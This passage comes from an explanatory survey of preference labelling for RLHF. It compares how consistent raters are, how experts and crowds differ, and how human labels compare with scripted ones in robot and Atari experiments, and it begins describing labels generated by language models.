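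The experiment shows that asking for a reason can't confirm a choice, because people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary. The swap came after the worker had made the choice that would normally become the label, and the new page showed only one reply, so workers had nothing to compare it with. Some probably noticed and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps and some explanations matched the reply the person had chosen.

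### Does removing inconsistent raters remove noise?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often seemed to answer almost at random. They looked for similar behaviour in AI data, using the *PluriHarms* scores and PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies.

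One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. One *PluriHarms* rater scored two differently worded requests for the same help, overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, at 100 and 0. Most ratings were more consistent. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

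It is less clear how often the raters had no preference. The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and attributed 25 to the person having no real preference. But that judgement depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in this group, although a careless click on a greeting would produce the same kind of difference. Both datasets also use scores, which Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest can be less consistent than direct comparisons.

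Their most prominent result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the *PluriHarms* requests. The researchers used language models to sort the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

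They split the raters at the median and repeatedly drew five people at a time from each half and from the whole group. They counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

This measure only tests whether a person gives similar scores to requests on the same theme; nobody had to rate the same request twice. In *PluriHarms*, requests on the same theme often deserve different scores, because Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, then selected a set with many borderline cases.

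If five privacy requests deserve scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a rater who gives exactly those scores, and is equally accurate on similar ranges in every other theme, has an inconsistency of about 1. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that value as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A rater who looks only at the theme, giving every privacy request 60 and every child-harm request 95, has an inconsistency of 0 and is counted as perfectly consistent.

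The filter also drops mostly lenient raters, so the remaining scores underrepresent people who see less harm. The consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But the scale itself could produce some of this pattern, because a strict rater's scores on a theme full of harmful requests soon approach the maximum of 100, where they have little room to vary. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter doesn't single out a demographic group.

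The size of the effect also needs adjusting. Keeping only the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. The 18.6% figure seems to include the 11 verdicts that flipped from keeping only the inconsistent half. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The researchers also didn't test removing a random half, which would probably flip some borderline verdicts too.

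Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model. An earlier result gives little reason to expect it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out workers with low agreement rates didn't improve the reward model. It also reports that keeping the labels workers felt unsure about was better than dropping them.

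### What the labels are for

Whether dropping lenient raters is a mistake depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers, which call for different tests of quality.

In the role Coyne calls extension, labellers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. A labeller who disagrees with the designers is wrong in this role, so gold questions with the designers' answers are a fair test. InstructGPT and the 2020 summarisation project both used labellers this way, and InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences". The summarisation project's 77% agreement between labellers and researchers is the most relevant figure because it measures how well labellers matched the designers' judgement.

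Labellers can also supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true. Competent people should converge on the answer, so agreement between them is a useful sign. If the evidence is about what a community thinks, high agreement can be a bad sign. Suppose a town is split 60–40 on whether a joke is offensive. Two residents picked at random will agree only 52% of the time, and a much higher rate would suggest that the sample doesn't represent the town.

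In the third role, authority, a representative group has a say because of who its members are, much like a small legislature, and its decision counts even if the designers would have chosen differently. It is better to judge such a group by how its members were chosen and whether the developer followed their decision, because gold questions and agreement rates can't show whether it has done its job.

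Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 project as mainly evidence, because it let crowd workers interpret the criteria themselves. On that reading, the workers' 63% agreement with the company's researchers isn't a failure in itself. Their frequent preference for answers with broken web links is more worrying, because whether a link works is a question of fact. Coyne recommends splitting up the work so that each kind of judgement gets the role that suits it. For example, a developer might hire people with relevant knowledge to check accuracy and ask a representative sample what counts as offensive.

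Asking the same person the same question twice is useful in all three roles, because an answer that changes within an hour is poor evidence of what anyone thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, at least 20 items apart. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 job.

They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per labeller. For a choice between two options, that is too few to judge one person. Someone who prefers A three times out of four will repeat an earlier answer 62.5% of the time, against 50% for someone clicking at random. That 12.5-point gap is smaller than the margin of error for 20 repeats, which is about 20 points either way. Pooled across 50 labellers, 20 repeats each would give 1,000 pairs of answers and a margin of about three points, enough to measure how stable the labels are overall but not to decide whom to remove.

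## Do experts give better labels than nonexperts?

One expert usually gives better labels than one nonexpert, but a few nonexperts together can match an expert when the task includes all the information they need. When the right choice depends on knowledge they don't have, such as whether a medicine is safe for someone with a pacemaker, hiring more of them may not help.

### How many nonexperts equal one expert?

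The classic case for crowd labels, which predates RLHF, is *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk to redo five language tasks that already had labels from experts or other trusted sources. Ten workers answered each question, and the researchers averaged numerical answers or took a majority vote. Like preference labelling, the tasks involved quick judgements with a fixed set of answers, though none compared AI outputs.

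| Task | Result from ten workers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 0.69 correlation with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 0.952 correlation with earlier scores | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed 91–96% of the time |
| Decide which of two events came first | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
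| Choose the meaning of "president" | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best automatic system |

In the headline task, six experts had each scored 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. A single expert's scores had an average correlation of 0.60 with the other experts' scores (1 would be a perfect match), while a single worker's scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' scores. Averaging four workers' scores raised the correlation to 0.61, so Snow and colleagues concluded that four nonexpert labels were as good as one expert label.

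The number of workers needed to match one expert varied a lot between emotions. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert, at 0.69 against 0.71. The comparison also slightly favors the workers, since averaging several experts' labels would have improved the experts' scores too.

Experts also make mistakes. The workers' majority answer differed from the official answer on only one of the 177 "president" questions. In that case the official answer was wrong, because it marked "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company.

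Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict a headline's emotions from its words, then tested it against the experts' average scores on 900 new headlines. For five of the seven ratings, training on one worker's label per headline gave better predictions than training on one expert's labels. Averaged over all seven, the correlation was 0.137 after training on nonexpert labels and 0.122 after training on expert labels. Training on all ten workers' labels raised it to 0.191.

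The nonexpert labels were worse but trained a better program, probably because each expert-trained program learned the habits of a single expert, who had labelled all 100 headlines. A set of nonexpert labels could come from several people, whose habits would partly cancel out. If that is the reason, the advantage came from using more people, and splitting the headlines among several experts might have worked just as well. All these correlations are low, and the program was far simpler than a modern reward model, so the result is weak evidence about RLHF.

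The prices Snow and colleagues paid are also out of date. They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82, or about a tenth of a cent each. GEAR's workers received about 35 times as much per answer.

### A test with four groups of labellers

The simulated navigation task in GEAR, the robot-learning system described earlier, gives a direct comparison of how different people's labels affect training. Balsells and colleagues trained the same system on labels from four sources:

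| Source | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on Mechanical Turk | 66 | 445 |
| Volunteers from a university mailing list, mostly experts in computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |
| An acquaintance of the researchers with no background in either field | 1 | 327 |
| A robotics expert who knew the project and its algorithm well | 1 | 341 |

Training succeeded with all four, and Balsells and colleagues report that nonexpert labels didn't make the result worse. This finding is more useful than a high agreement rate because it shows how the labels affected the policy.

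The experiment doesn't show that expertise is worthless, or that the four sets of labels were equally good. The expert group supplied 69% more labels than the Mechanical Turk workers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of label quality from that of quantity. Two of the sources were single people, who may not be typical of experts or nonexperts. The question was also easy to answer by eye. Labellers saw two positions on a map of four rooms and chose the one closer to the goal, a task in which a robotics degree gives little advantage.

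The Mechanical Turk workers were also a selected group of nonexperts. They all held Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which requires a good record on earlier jobs. The researchers accepted their work only if they answered every question and gave at most one wrong answer and one "I don't know" on the four gold questions. GEAR uses labels only to decide where to explore next, so it tolerates labeling mistakes better than a method that uses the labels directly as a reward.

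Balsells and colleagues then trained two real robots with labels from Mechanical Turk alone. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with 453 labels from 40 workers, and a robot arm learned to push a bowl with 200 labels from 22 workers. Both started from about ten demonstrations in which a person controlled the robot. These runs show that nonexpert labels can be good enough outside a simulator, but they had no expert group for comparison.

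### When experts and crowds judge the same answers

Chatbot answers are harder to judge than positions on a map. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowd labels in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so those pairs had no single expert label. Jha's main analysis therefore used only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts and the crowd gave different labels on 23.6% of these, including pairs that only one group called a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

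Ordinary disagreement could produce much of this apparently large effect of expertise. Suppose that experts and crowd workers are interchangeable, and that on every pair of responses each labeller has a 65% chance of giving the most popular answer, which is that one response is better, and a 17.5% chance of giving each of the other two answers (the other response, or a tie). Two labellers then agree 48% of the time, close to the experts' actual rate. When two labellers agree on an answer and two others also agree on one, the two answers differ 23% of the time and name opposite winners 11% of the time. Jha's figures are almost the same. Real questions vary in difficulty, which would probably lower both predicted rates, so expertise may explain some of the disagreement, but we can't tell how much from these figures alone.

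Jha compared how the researchers who built MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, and the experts they had recruited judged the same answers. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. These two knowledgeable groups chose opposite winners about as often as the experts and the crowd did in MultiPref.

In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six chatbots' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Each chatbot appeared in about 3,500 comparisons, so shifts that large are probably not due to chance, but they were too small to change the ranking of the six. Jha estimates that with ten chatbots spread over the same range, the same switch would change the ranking 86% of the time.

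None of this shows which group was right, because the questions had no answer key. Jha conjectures that the choice of labellers would affect a reward model, but didn't train one on either set of labels. If experts and crowds consistently like different things, a reward model would learn the preferences of whichever group labelled its data, however many labels it had.

### What nonexperts miss

Medicine is a clearer example because doctors can check whether an answer is accurate. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions people had asked on a health website and had a language model answer them. Four doctors judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers combined the verdicts and classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

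They then showed members of the public a mix of low-accuracy AI answers, high-accuracy AI answers and answers from the website's doctors. Without knowing who had written them, people found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they were likely to follow the advice, some of which was potentially harmful.

The AI's smooth writing may have helped to hide the problem. The doctors' replies were often terse or badly punctuated. In a separate experiment, participants rated how well they understood each answer on a five-point scale, and the low-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.56, compared with 4.32 for the doctors' answers. People who can't check the medical content have little besides clarity to judge by, so they may mistake a clear answer for a correct one.

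The same participants tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. They were judging authorship rather than accuracy, but the result suggests that asking nonexperts how sure they are isn't a reliable way to find which of their labels to ignore.

The experiment is a limited test of preference labels. People scored one answer at a time, and they might have spotted errors more easily by comparing an accurate answer with an inaccurate one. Answers labeled "low accuracy" weren't always wrong, since four verdicts of "maybe" were enough for that label. The answers also came from a model of 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but there is no reason to expect patients to notice the remaining ones more easily.

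If nonexperts do make this mistake when choosing between answers, collecting votes from more of them can make the labels worse. If only 45% of people would choose the accurate answer because the inaccurate one reads better, a majority vote of 15 people will pick the accurate answer only about 35% of the time. Averaging worked for Snow and colleagues because the workers mostly made different mistakes. It can't correct a mistake that most people share, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn to reward inaccurate answers that read well.

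Good writing can sway experts too. Shekar and colleagues report that both experts and nonexperts found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors' answers, and that experts rated AI answers higher when they didn't know the source. Experts are more likely than nonexperts to catch an error, but only if they check for one.

Nonexperts also miss some problems that take no special knowledge to notice. The crowd workers who preferred answers with broken web links could have found the problem by clicking the links, and the labellers who rewarded copied sentences could have read the whole article. Paying workers to spend more time, or giving them a search engine, may fix errors like these more cheaply than hiring a specialist.

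### The move towards specialists

Paid labelling has been moving towards people who can catch harder errors. In 2017, contractors labelling Atari play needed only a few minutes of practice, but in 2025, HelpSteer3's science and code labellers needed a degree or work experience.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) describes a test for reward models that handle images as well as text. Its creators hired experts through the labelling company Surge AI, at $250 an hour, to judge answers in mathematics and 30 academic subjects. Even at that price, two of their main challenges were finding people who could judge the answers accurately and getting the experts to agree with one another. The researchers told the experts to concentrate on major errors and omissions.

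They also asked experts comparing two answers to judge whether each was correct, as well as which was better. If only one was correct, it won. The expert's preference counted only when both were correct or both were wrong. This is a sensible use of expensive experts, since their training helps them judge whether an answer is true more than how long it should be.

One likely reason for the shift is that models have improved. When chatbots often wrote nonsense, almost anyone could pick the better of two answers. As the obvious errors disappear, a larger share of the remaining ones are errors that only a specialist would notice.

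Another possible reason is that language models can now supply the kind of label a crowd would give. Jha had three openly available models judge a sample of the MultiPref pairs. All three agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. Jha doesn't know why, but suggests, without having tested it, that developers had trained the models on labels from crowd workers. If the pattern holds for other models, a developer who already has cheap model labels will learn more from an expert than from another crowd worker.

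Hiring specialists only helps while they know something the model doesn't. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report tests of public AI models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They conclude that the models' abilities needed for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A specialist who can't write a better program than the model may struggle to judge which of its two programs is better.

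Nonexperts won't necessarily struggle to label work, because judging it can be much easier than producing it. A reviewer can notice that a program crashes without being able to write a working one. For code, though, developers often don't need the reviewer's preference, because a computer can run the program, measure its speed and turn the result into a reward.

People keep more of an advantage over AI models on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks from METR's tests. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second task is close to preference labelling because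 it involves judging how good a piece of writing is.

That advantage may not last, since METR rated newer models as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So specialists are most useful as labellers on work that is hard to check, where they are also likely to disagree with each other.

### When is an expert worth the money?

If $k$ nonexperts together are as accurate as one expert, the nonexperts are cheaper when

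$$k\,w_n\,t_n < w_e\,t_e$$

where $w_n$ and $w_e$ are the hourly pay of a nonexpert and an expert, and $t_n$ and $t_e$ are the times they take to judge one item.

This comparison assumes that experts and nonexperts take the same time. At GEAR's rate of $15 an hour, four nonexperts cost $60 for an hour's work each, more than the $47 that an average professional in OpenAI's GDPval study would earn, so the expert is the better buy even on the kind of task where crowds do well. At the $7 an hour that some annotators earn, four nonexperts cost only $28, but nine cost $63, again more than the professional. The crowd is cheaper than a $250-an-hour specialist in all of these cases.

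Pay is easy to look up, but $k$ is harder to determine. It tends to be small when the labeller can see everything that matters, as when comparing two positions on a map or judging whether one sentence follows from another. It also stays small when labellers make different mistakes, because extra labels then cancel them out. It grows when the outputs are nearly equal in quality. When the worse output is more convincing, no number of nonexperts may be enough.

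The subject of a task is only a rough guide to whether it needs expert labellers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-technology papers describe their labellers, sorts tasks by the expertise they need. It lists medical and legal judgements among the tasks that need specialists, and "binary preference judgments on everyday content" among those that anyone can do. But a doctor should judge whether a medical answer is safe, while a patient is a better judge of whether patients can understand it. An everyday question about cooking or travel can also depend on a fact that most people would get wrong.

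For matters of taste, a labeler's extra training may even be a drawback. An editor and an ordinary reader may want different things from a story, and if the product is for ordinary readers, the editor's labels will train it towards the wrong goal. Expertise helps when the labels are meant to measure something an expert can know but the user can't easily see.

To estimate $k$ before committing to a large order, a developer can have several nonexperts label a few hundred pairs whose answers specialists have already checked, then measure how often the majority is right with one, three, five or more votes. If accuracy is still rising with the largest group, more nonexperts may be enough. If it levels off too low, or falls as the group grows, the developer needs people who know more, or a way for the existing labellers to check the facts.

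## How do human labels compare with labels computed from a known reward?

On simulated robots and video games, policies trained on human labels usually perform about as well as those trained on labels computed from a known reward, or somewhat worse, and occasionally better. Human labels mostly do worse when the difference between two clips affects the reward but is hard to see, or when the labelers are teaching a slightly different goal from the one the reward measures.

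### How the test works

In a game or simulator that computes a score, researchers train three copies of a policy and compare the true scores they earn. One copy trains directly on the score. The other two never see it and learn from comparisons instead, one using labels that a script computes from the score and the other using human labels. The gap between the first copy and the script-trained copy measures how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons. The gap between the script-trained copy and the human-trained copy measures how much is lost by using human labels instead of computed ones.

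Human error explains only part of that second gap. A script is error-free only by the standard of a written reward, and people may be judging something else. To keep the comparison fair, Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from their robot tasks, because torque isn't visible in a video. They also told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip.

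### The 2017 comparison

Christiano and colleagues trained policies with 700 human labels for each of eight simulated robot tasks, and compared them with policies trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels computed from the known reward. Depending on the task, 700 human labels did about as well as 350 to 700 computed ones.

Human labels did clearly better than labels computed from the true reward on Ant, a robot with several legs. Part of this advantage came from the contractors' instructions, which helped teach the task by putting standing upright first and speed second. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

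On seven Atari games, training on 5,500 human labels usually worked as well as, or slightly worse than, training on the same number of labels computed from the known reward. The results were often comparable to those from 3,300 computed labels, which is 40% fewer. The researchers suggested three possible causes for the gap: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace. They didn't test which mattered most.

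Two games stood out. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, which may be because short clips of the game can be confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human labels produced a better policy than the script's labels did. A policy that drives at random rarely passes another car, so the script had few passes to reward, whereas people tended to reward any progress towards passing. The policy trained on human labels also beat one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm.

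These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. Training runs vary a lot, so one run can't reliably show a small difference. Because time was short, one of the authors labelled two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. The authors also supplied the labels for all the new behaviours, including the backflip. The backflip therefore shows what the system's builders could teach it, which contractors might not have managed.

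### Mistakes or a different goal?

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to separate human mistakes from differences in what people were teaching. Their policies started from recordings of expert play on nine games, then trained on up to 6,800 labels from either a script or contractors with no reinforcement learning experience. Human labels did better than the script's only on Beamrider, clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well on the rest. As in 2017, each human result came from one run.

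The contractors made mistakes on 5–10% of pairs. To see how much harm this did, the researchers made the script give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates of 5–10% made little difference except on Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with rare rewards. So random mistakes probably don't explain the poor results on Breakout and Pong.

On those two games, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The resulting reward model sometimes made dropping the ball worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit. The contractors may have just been following instructions. The 2017 instructions for Breakout list hitting the ball ahead of breaking the blocks, and the 2018 contractors may have had the same guide. On Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the player died, although deaths don't affect the game's score, and the policy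 became passive.

Rewarding partial progress helped on Enduro in 2017, but it can also backfire. Ibarz and colleagues found that their labeller preferred clips that seemed to explore in a promising direction, and that this preference trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The advantage on Enduro also depended on the learning algorithm. With a different algorithm, scripted labels produced a score of about 1,600 without recordings of expert play, compared with 0 for the 2017 system.

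### Fifty votes on every pair

The most thorough comparison comes from Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one policy on the true reward, one on scripted labels and one on crowd labels. Training lasted 500,000 steps and included ten rounds of labelling, the last at step 190,000. The policies trained on labels learned from 100 labelled pairs in each round, or 1,000 in total.

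Fifty people judged each pair, with the usual options of a tie and "cannot tell", and the most common answer became the label. The researchers collected answers on 200 pairs per round, twice as many as they needed, and dropped any pair for which "cannot tell" was the most common answer, at most 27 pairs in a round. In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

All the policies spent their first 10,000 steps exploring without any labels. The crowd and the script therefore judged the same clips in the first round, and these clips were the same for all three tasks. After that, each policy produced its own clips.

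The scores below show how much true reward each policy earned as a share of what the policy trained on the true reward earned at the same point:

| | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round labels on which crowd and script matched | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after one round, crowd labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score after one round, scripted labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average score up to step 190,000, crowd labels | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
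| Average score up to step 190,000, scripted labels | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average score after step 190,000, crowd labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average score after step 190,000, scripted labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, the crowd's labels had produced better policies on all three tasks, but over the whole labelling period the two sources were within 0.02 of each other. The comparison policy had probably barely started to learn after only one round, so the 1.01 for running doesn't mean that the simulated figure could run.

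The script's advantage appeared after the last round of labels. It was largest for standing, where the script-trained policy kept improving, reaching an average of 0.96, while the crowd-trained one stayed at about 0.6. The gaps for walking and running were much smaller.

Agreement with the script was a poor predictor of how useful the crowd's labels were. On the running task, the crowd and the script gave the same label only 58% of the time, yet the policies trained on each set of labels scored almost the same after one round. Part of the disagreement comes from ties, which the crowd often reported and the script never did.

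Agreement among the workers was also a poor guide to how well their labels worked. Averaged over the tasks, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for groups of labellers, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Workers therefore agreed least in the round where their labels beat the script's, and most just before the policies trained on their labels fell behind.

Metcalf and colleagues also tried training on only the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement. Training on 100 random pairs gave better results for standing (0.66 against 0.55) and walking (0.87 against 0.56), and similar results for running (1.01 against 1.08). The 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on every task. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the most-agreed and least-agreed groups shared 27 pairs, which probably makes the difference between them look smaller than it is. Keeping only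 the pairs with the most agreement seems unwise. These may be the pairs with the most obvious differences, and a reward model also has to learn about the less obvious ones.

### Why people might start well and fall behind

Ties may explain the early advantage. If both clips show the figure flailing on the floor, the script still labels one the winner, perhaps because it earned a hundredth of a point more, and the reward model learns from that label as if the win were clear. A person would call it a tie, which moves the model's scores for the two clips closer together. Metcalf and colleagues favour this explanation.

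They suggest that the later disadvantage arises because people struggle to compare two clips when both are close to the target behaviour. Their evidence for this is mixed. On walking, the crowd's labels matched the script's less often in the last two rounds. But on standing, where the crowd fell furthest behind, the labels matched slightly more often towards the end and ties became rarer, which is the opposite of what you would expect if people could no longer tell the clips apart. Perhaps the crowd agreed on criteria for good standing that differed from the simulator's.

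In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested more directly what happens when a labeller can't separate close pairs. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, starting from a policy that copied demonstrations. At each step, a planner generated 256 variations on the policy's plan, scored them with a reward model and combined them, giving the most weight to the highest scores. One author labelled 300 pairs of clips for the reward model without seeing the true scores. The author called 55 pairs ties and matched the true order on 97.6% of the other 245.

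The reward model predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy, the highest of any reward model trained. But when the planner optimized strongly for the model's scores, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, even though the copied policy alone had opened it every time.

The researchers then changed the labels on the same 300 pairs:

| Labels | Runs in which the drawer opened |
|---|---|
| The person's labels, including 55 ties | 0 of 20 |
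| All 300 pairs in their true order | 6 of 10 |
| The same, with 55 random pairs removed | 6 of 10 |
| The same, with the person's 55 ties removed | None |

So the planner needed the order of the close pairs, which the person couldn't see. This shows that nearly perfect labels can still lack information a system needs, but the test had only one labeller, an author rather than a nonexpert, and few runs. The result also didn't hold in a second task, sliding a plate, where human labels did better than deliberately noisy scripted labels on the same pairs.

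If both explanations are right, ties help when the differences between clips are mostly noise and hurt when only small differences are left to learn.

### Policies trained on recordings

Researchers still use scripted labels in many of these experiments. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used them for the main simulated tests in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and described this as common practice. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also used only scripted labels. When the researchers tried crowd labels, they suspected that their methods performed poorly because the labels mixed different people's preferences.

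Those crowd labels came from *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which offers the broadest comparison of crowd labels and scripted labels. About 100 paid workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics compared clips from existing recordings. Each worker received instructions and five worked examples, and the researchers discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on pairs an expert had checked. The policies then learned from the same recordings and gathered no new experience.

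These are the averages for one learning algorithm, using the simpler reward model for the three groups of robot tasks:

| Tasks | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Robots in mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (success rate) | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Crowd workers' labels did nearly as well as the computed labels on the first three groups of tasks and better on driving. One hammering task accounts for nearly all the difference on the robot hand, and most of that gap disappeared when the researchers used a larger reward model.

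Crowd labels also did better on average in all five Atari games, but in three of them the lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The lead was larger in Breakout and Qbert. In Breakout, the crowd-trained policy scored 33.5 and the script-trained one 3.0, the reverse of what Ibarz and colleagues had found. In Qbert, where human labels had failed in 2017, the crowd-trained policy scored 11,302 and the script-trained one 8,171. Enduro scores were almost level, perhaps because a policy that learns from recordings doesn't have to discover how to pass a car. The games in which human labels do better evidently depend on the training method, the clips and the instructions.

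Bakshi and Bose report that these crowd labels matched the true order on 73% of pairs for one set of recordings of Cheetah, a running robot, and 64% for a set of Hopper, a one-legged robot. The crowd-trained policy still scored higher than the script-trained one on those Hopper recordings, 87.1 to 70.1, but lower on Cheetah, 38.0 to 43.0. Both results are weak evidence because they rest on averages of three runs, and the Hopper result reversed with the larger reward model, where the crowd-trained policy scored 22.7 and the script-trained one 64.4.

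### What the script leaves out

People can disagree with a script that computes labels from a known reward for reasons other than ignorance. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues, who are experts in the field, labelled the clips themselves, and their labels still often differed from the script's. In one maze task, they could see which way the robot was heading, which the script didn't take into account.

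Labels computed by a script also match the usual reward model's assumption that labellers add up the reward from each moment of a clip. People may instead give more weight to a crucial turn or a fall. With human labels on four maze tasks, the usual model led to an average score of 20.2, compared with 58.8 for training on the true reward. A model that took account of earlier events and weighted some moments more than others reached 49.4. Some of the apparent disadvantage of human labels may therefore come from the reward model.

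Human labels sometimes produce better results than scripted ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one combination of reward model and learning algorithm did much worse with scripted labels, and concluded that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

People may also judge a clip by what they expect to happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes how these expectations can mislead them. If one clip shows a robot starting along a risky shortcut and another shows it taking a safe route, a labeller who overestimates the robot's skill may prefer the shortcut, even though this robot will probably fail. A labeller who underestimates its skill may prefer the safe route when the shortcut would have succeeded. Telling people to judge only what they see, as Christiano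 and colleagues did, should reduce this problem, but it also stops labellers from using accurate predictions.

### What 50 votes mean for cheaper designs

Metcalf and colleagues collected 10,000 answers in each round to produce 100 training labels. Few developers could afford to do the same.

A majority vote among this many people removes most random mistakes. If each person has a 60% chance of picking the better clip and people make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three people is right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 50 about 92%. The late gap between the crowd and the script therefore probably comes mainly from things the voters had in common, such as differences none of them could see or a shared idea of what good standing looks like. Adding voters wouldn't correct these shared errors.

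A developer who collected only one vote per pair would face the same shared problems, plus random mistakes. The random mistakes would probably be most common in the early rounds, when kappa was only about 0.1, so the crowd's early advantage might shrink or disappear. Metcalf and colleagues didn't report training on fewer votes, so the size of the loss is unknown. The Atari tests with deliberate errors suggest the loss could be small if people are wrong only 5–10% of the time. But a much larger share of single votes could be wrong when both clips show a figure flailing on the floor.

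## When can a language model do the labelling?

A language model can do most of the labelling when the developer has a small set of trusted human labels to test it on. In 2023, models already labelled summaries and chatbot answers about as well as crowd workers, for a tenth of the price or less. The best current models agree with experts on some professional tasks about as often as the experts agree with one another, but they still do much worse on others, such as comparing medical answers.

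### How a model label is made

Training on model labels is often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe how to make one label:

1. Write a prompt that explains the task. It may also include a rubric (a list of what makes an answer good) or a few worked examples.
2. Add the question and both answers, and ask the model to explain which is better.
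3. Add that explanation to the prompt and ask for a verdict, "1" or "2". The model's probabilities for those two replies become the label, for example (0.6, 0.4).
4. Repeat with the answers in the opposite order, and average the two results.

The reward model then trains on these probabilities as it would on human choices. Lambert notes that developers now use the same method to evaluate finished models and to turn rubrics into rewards.

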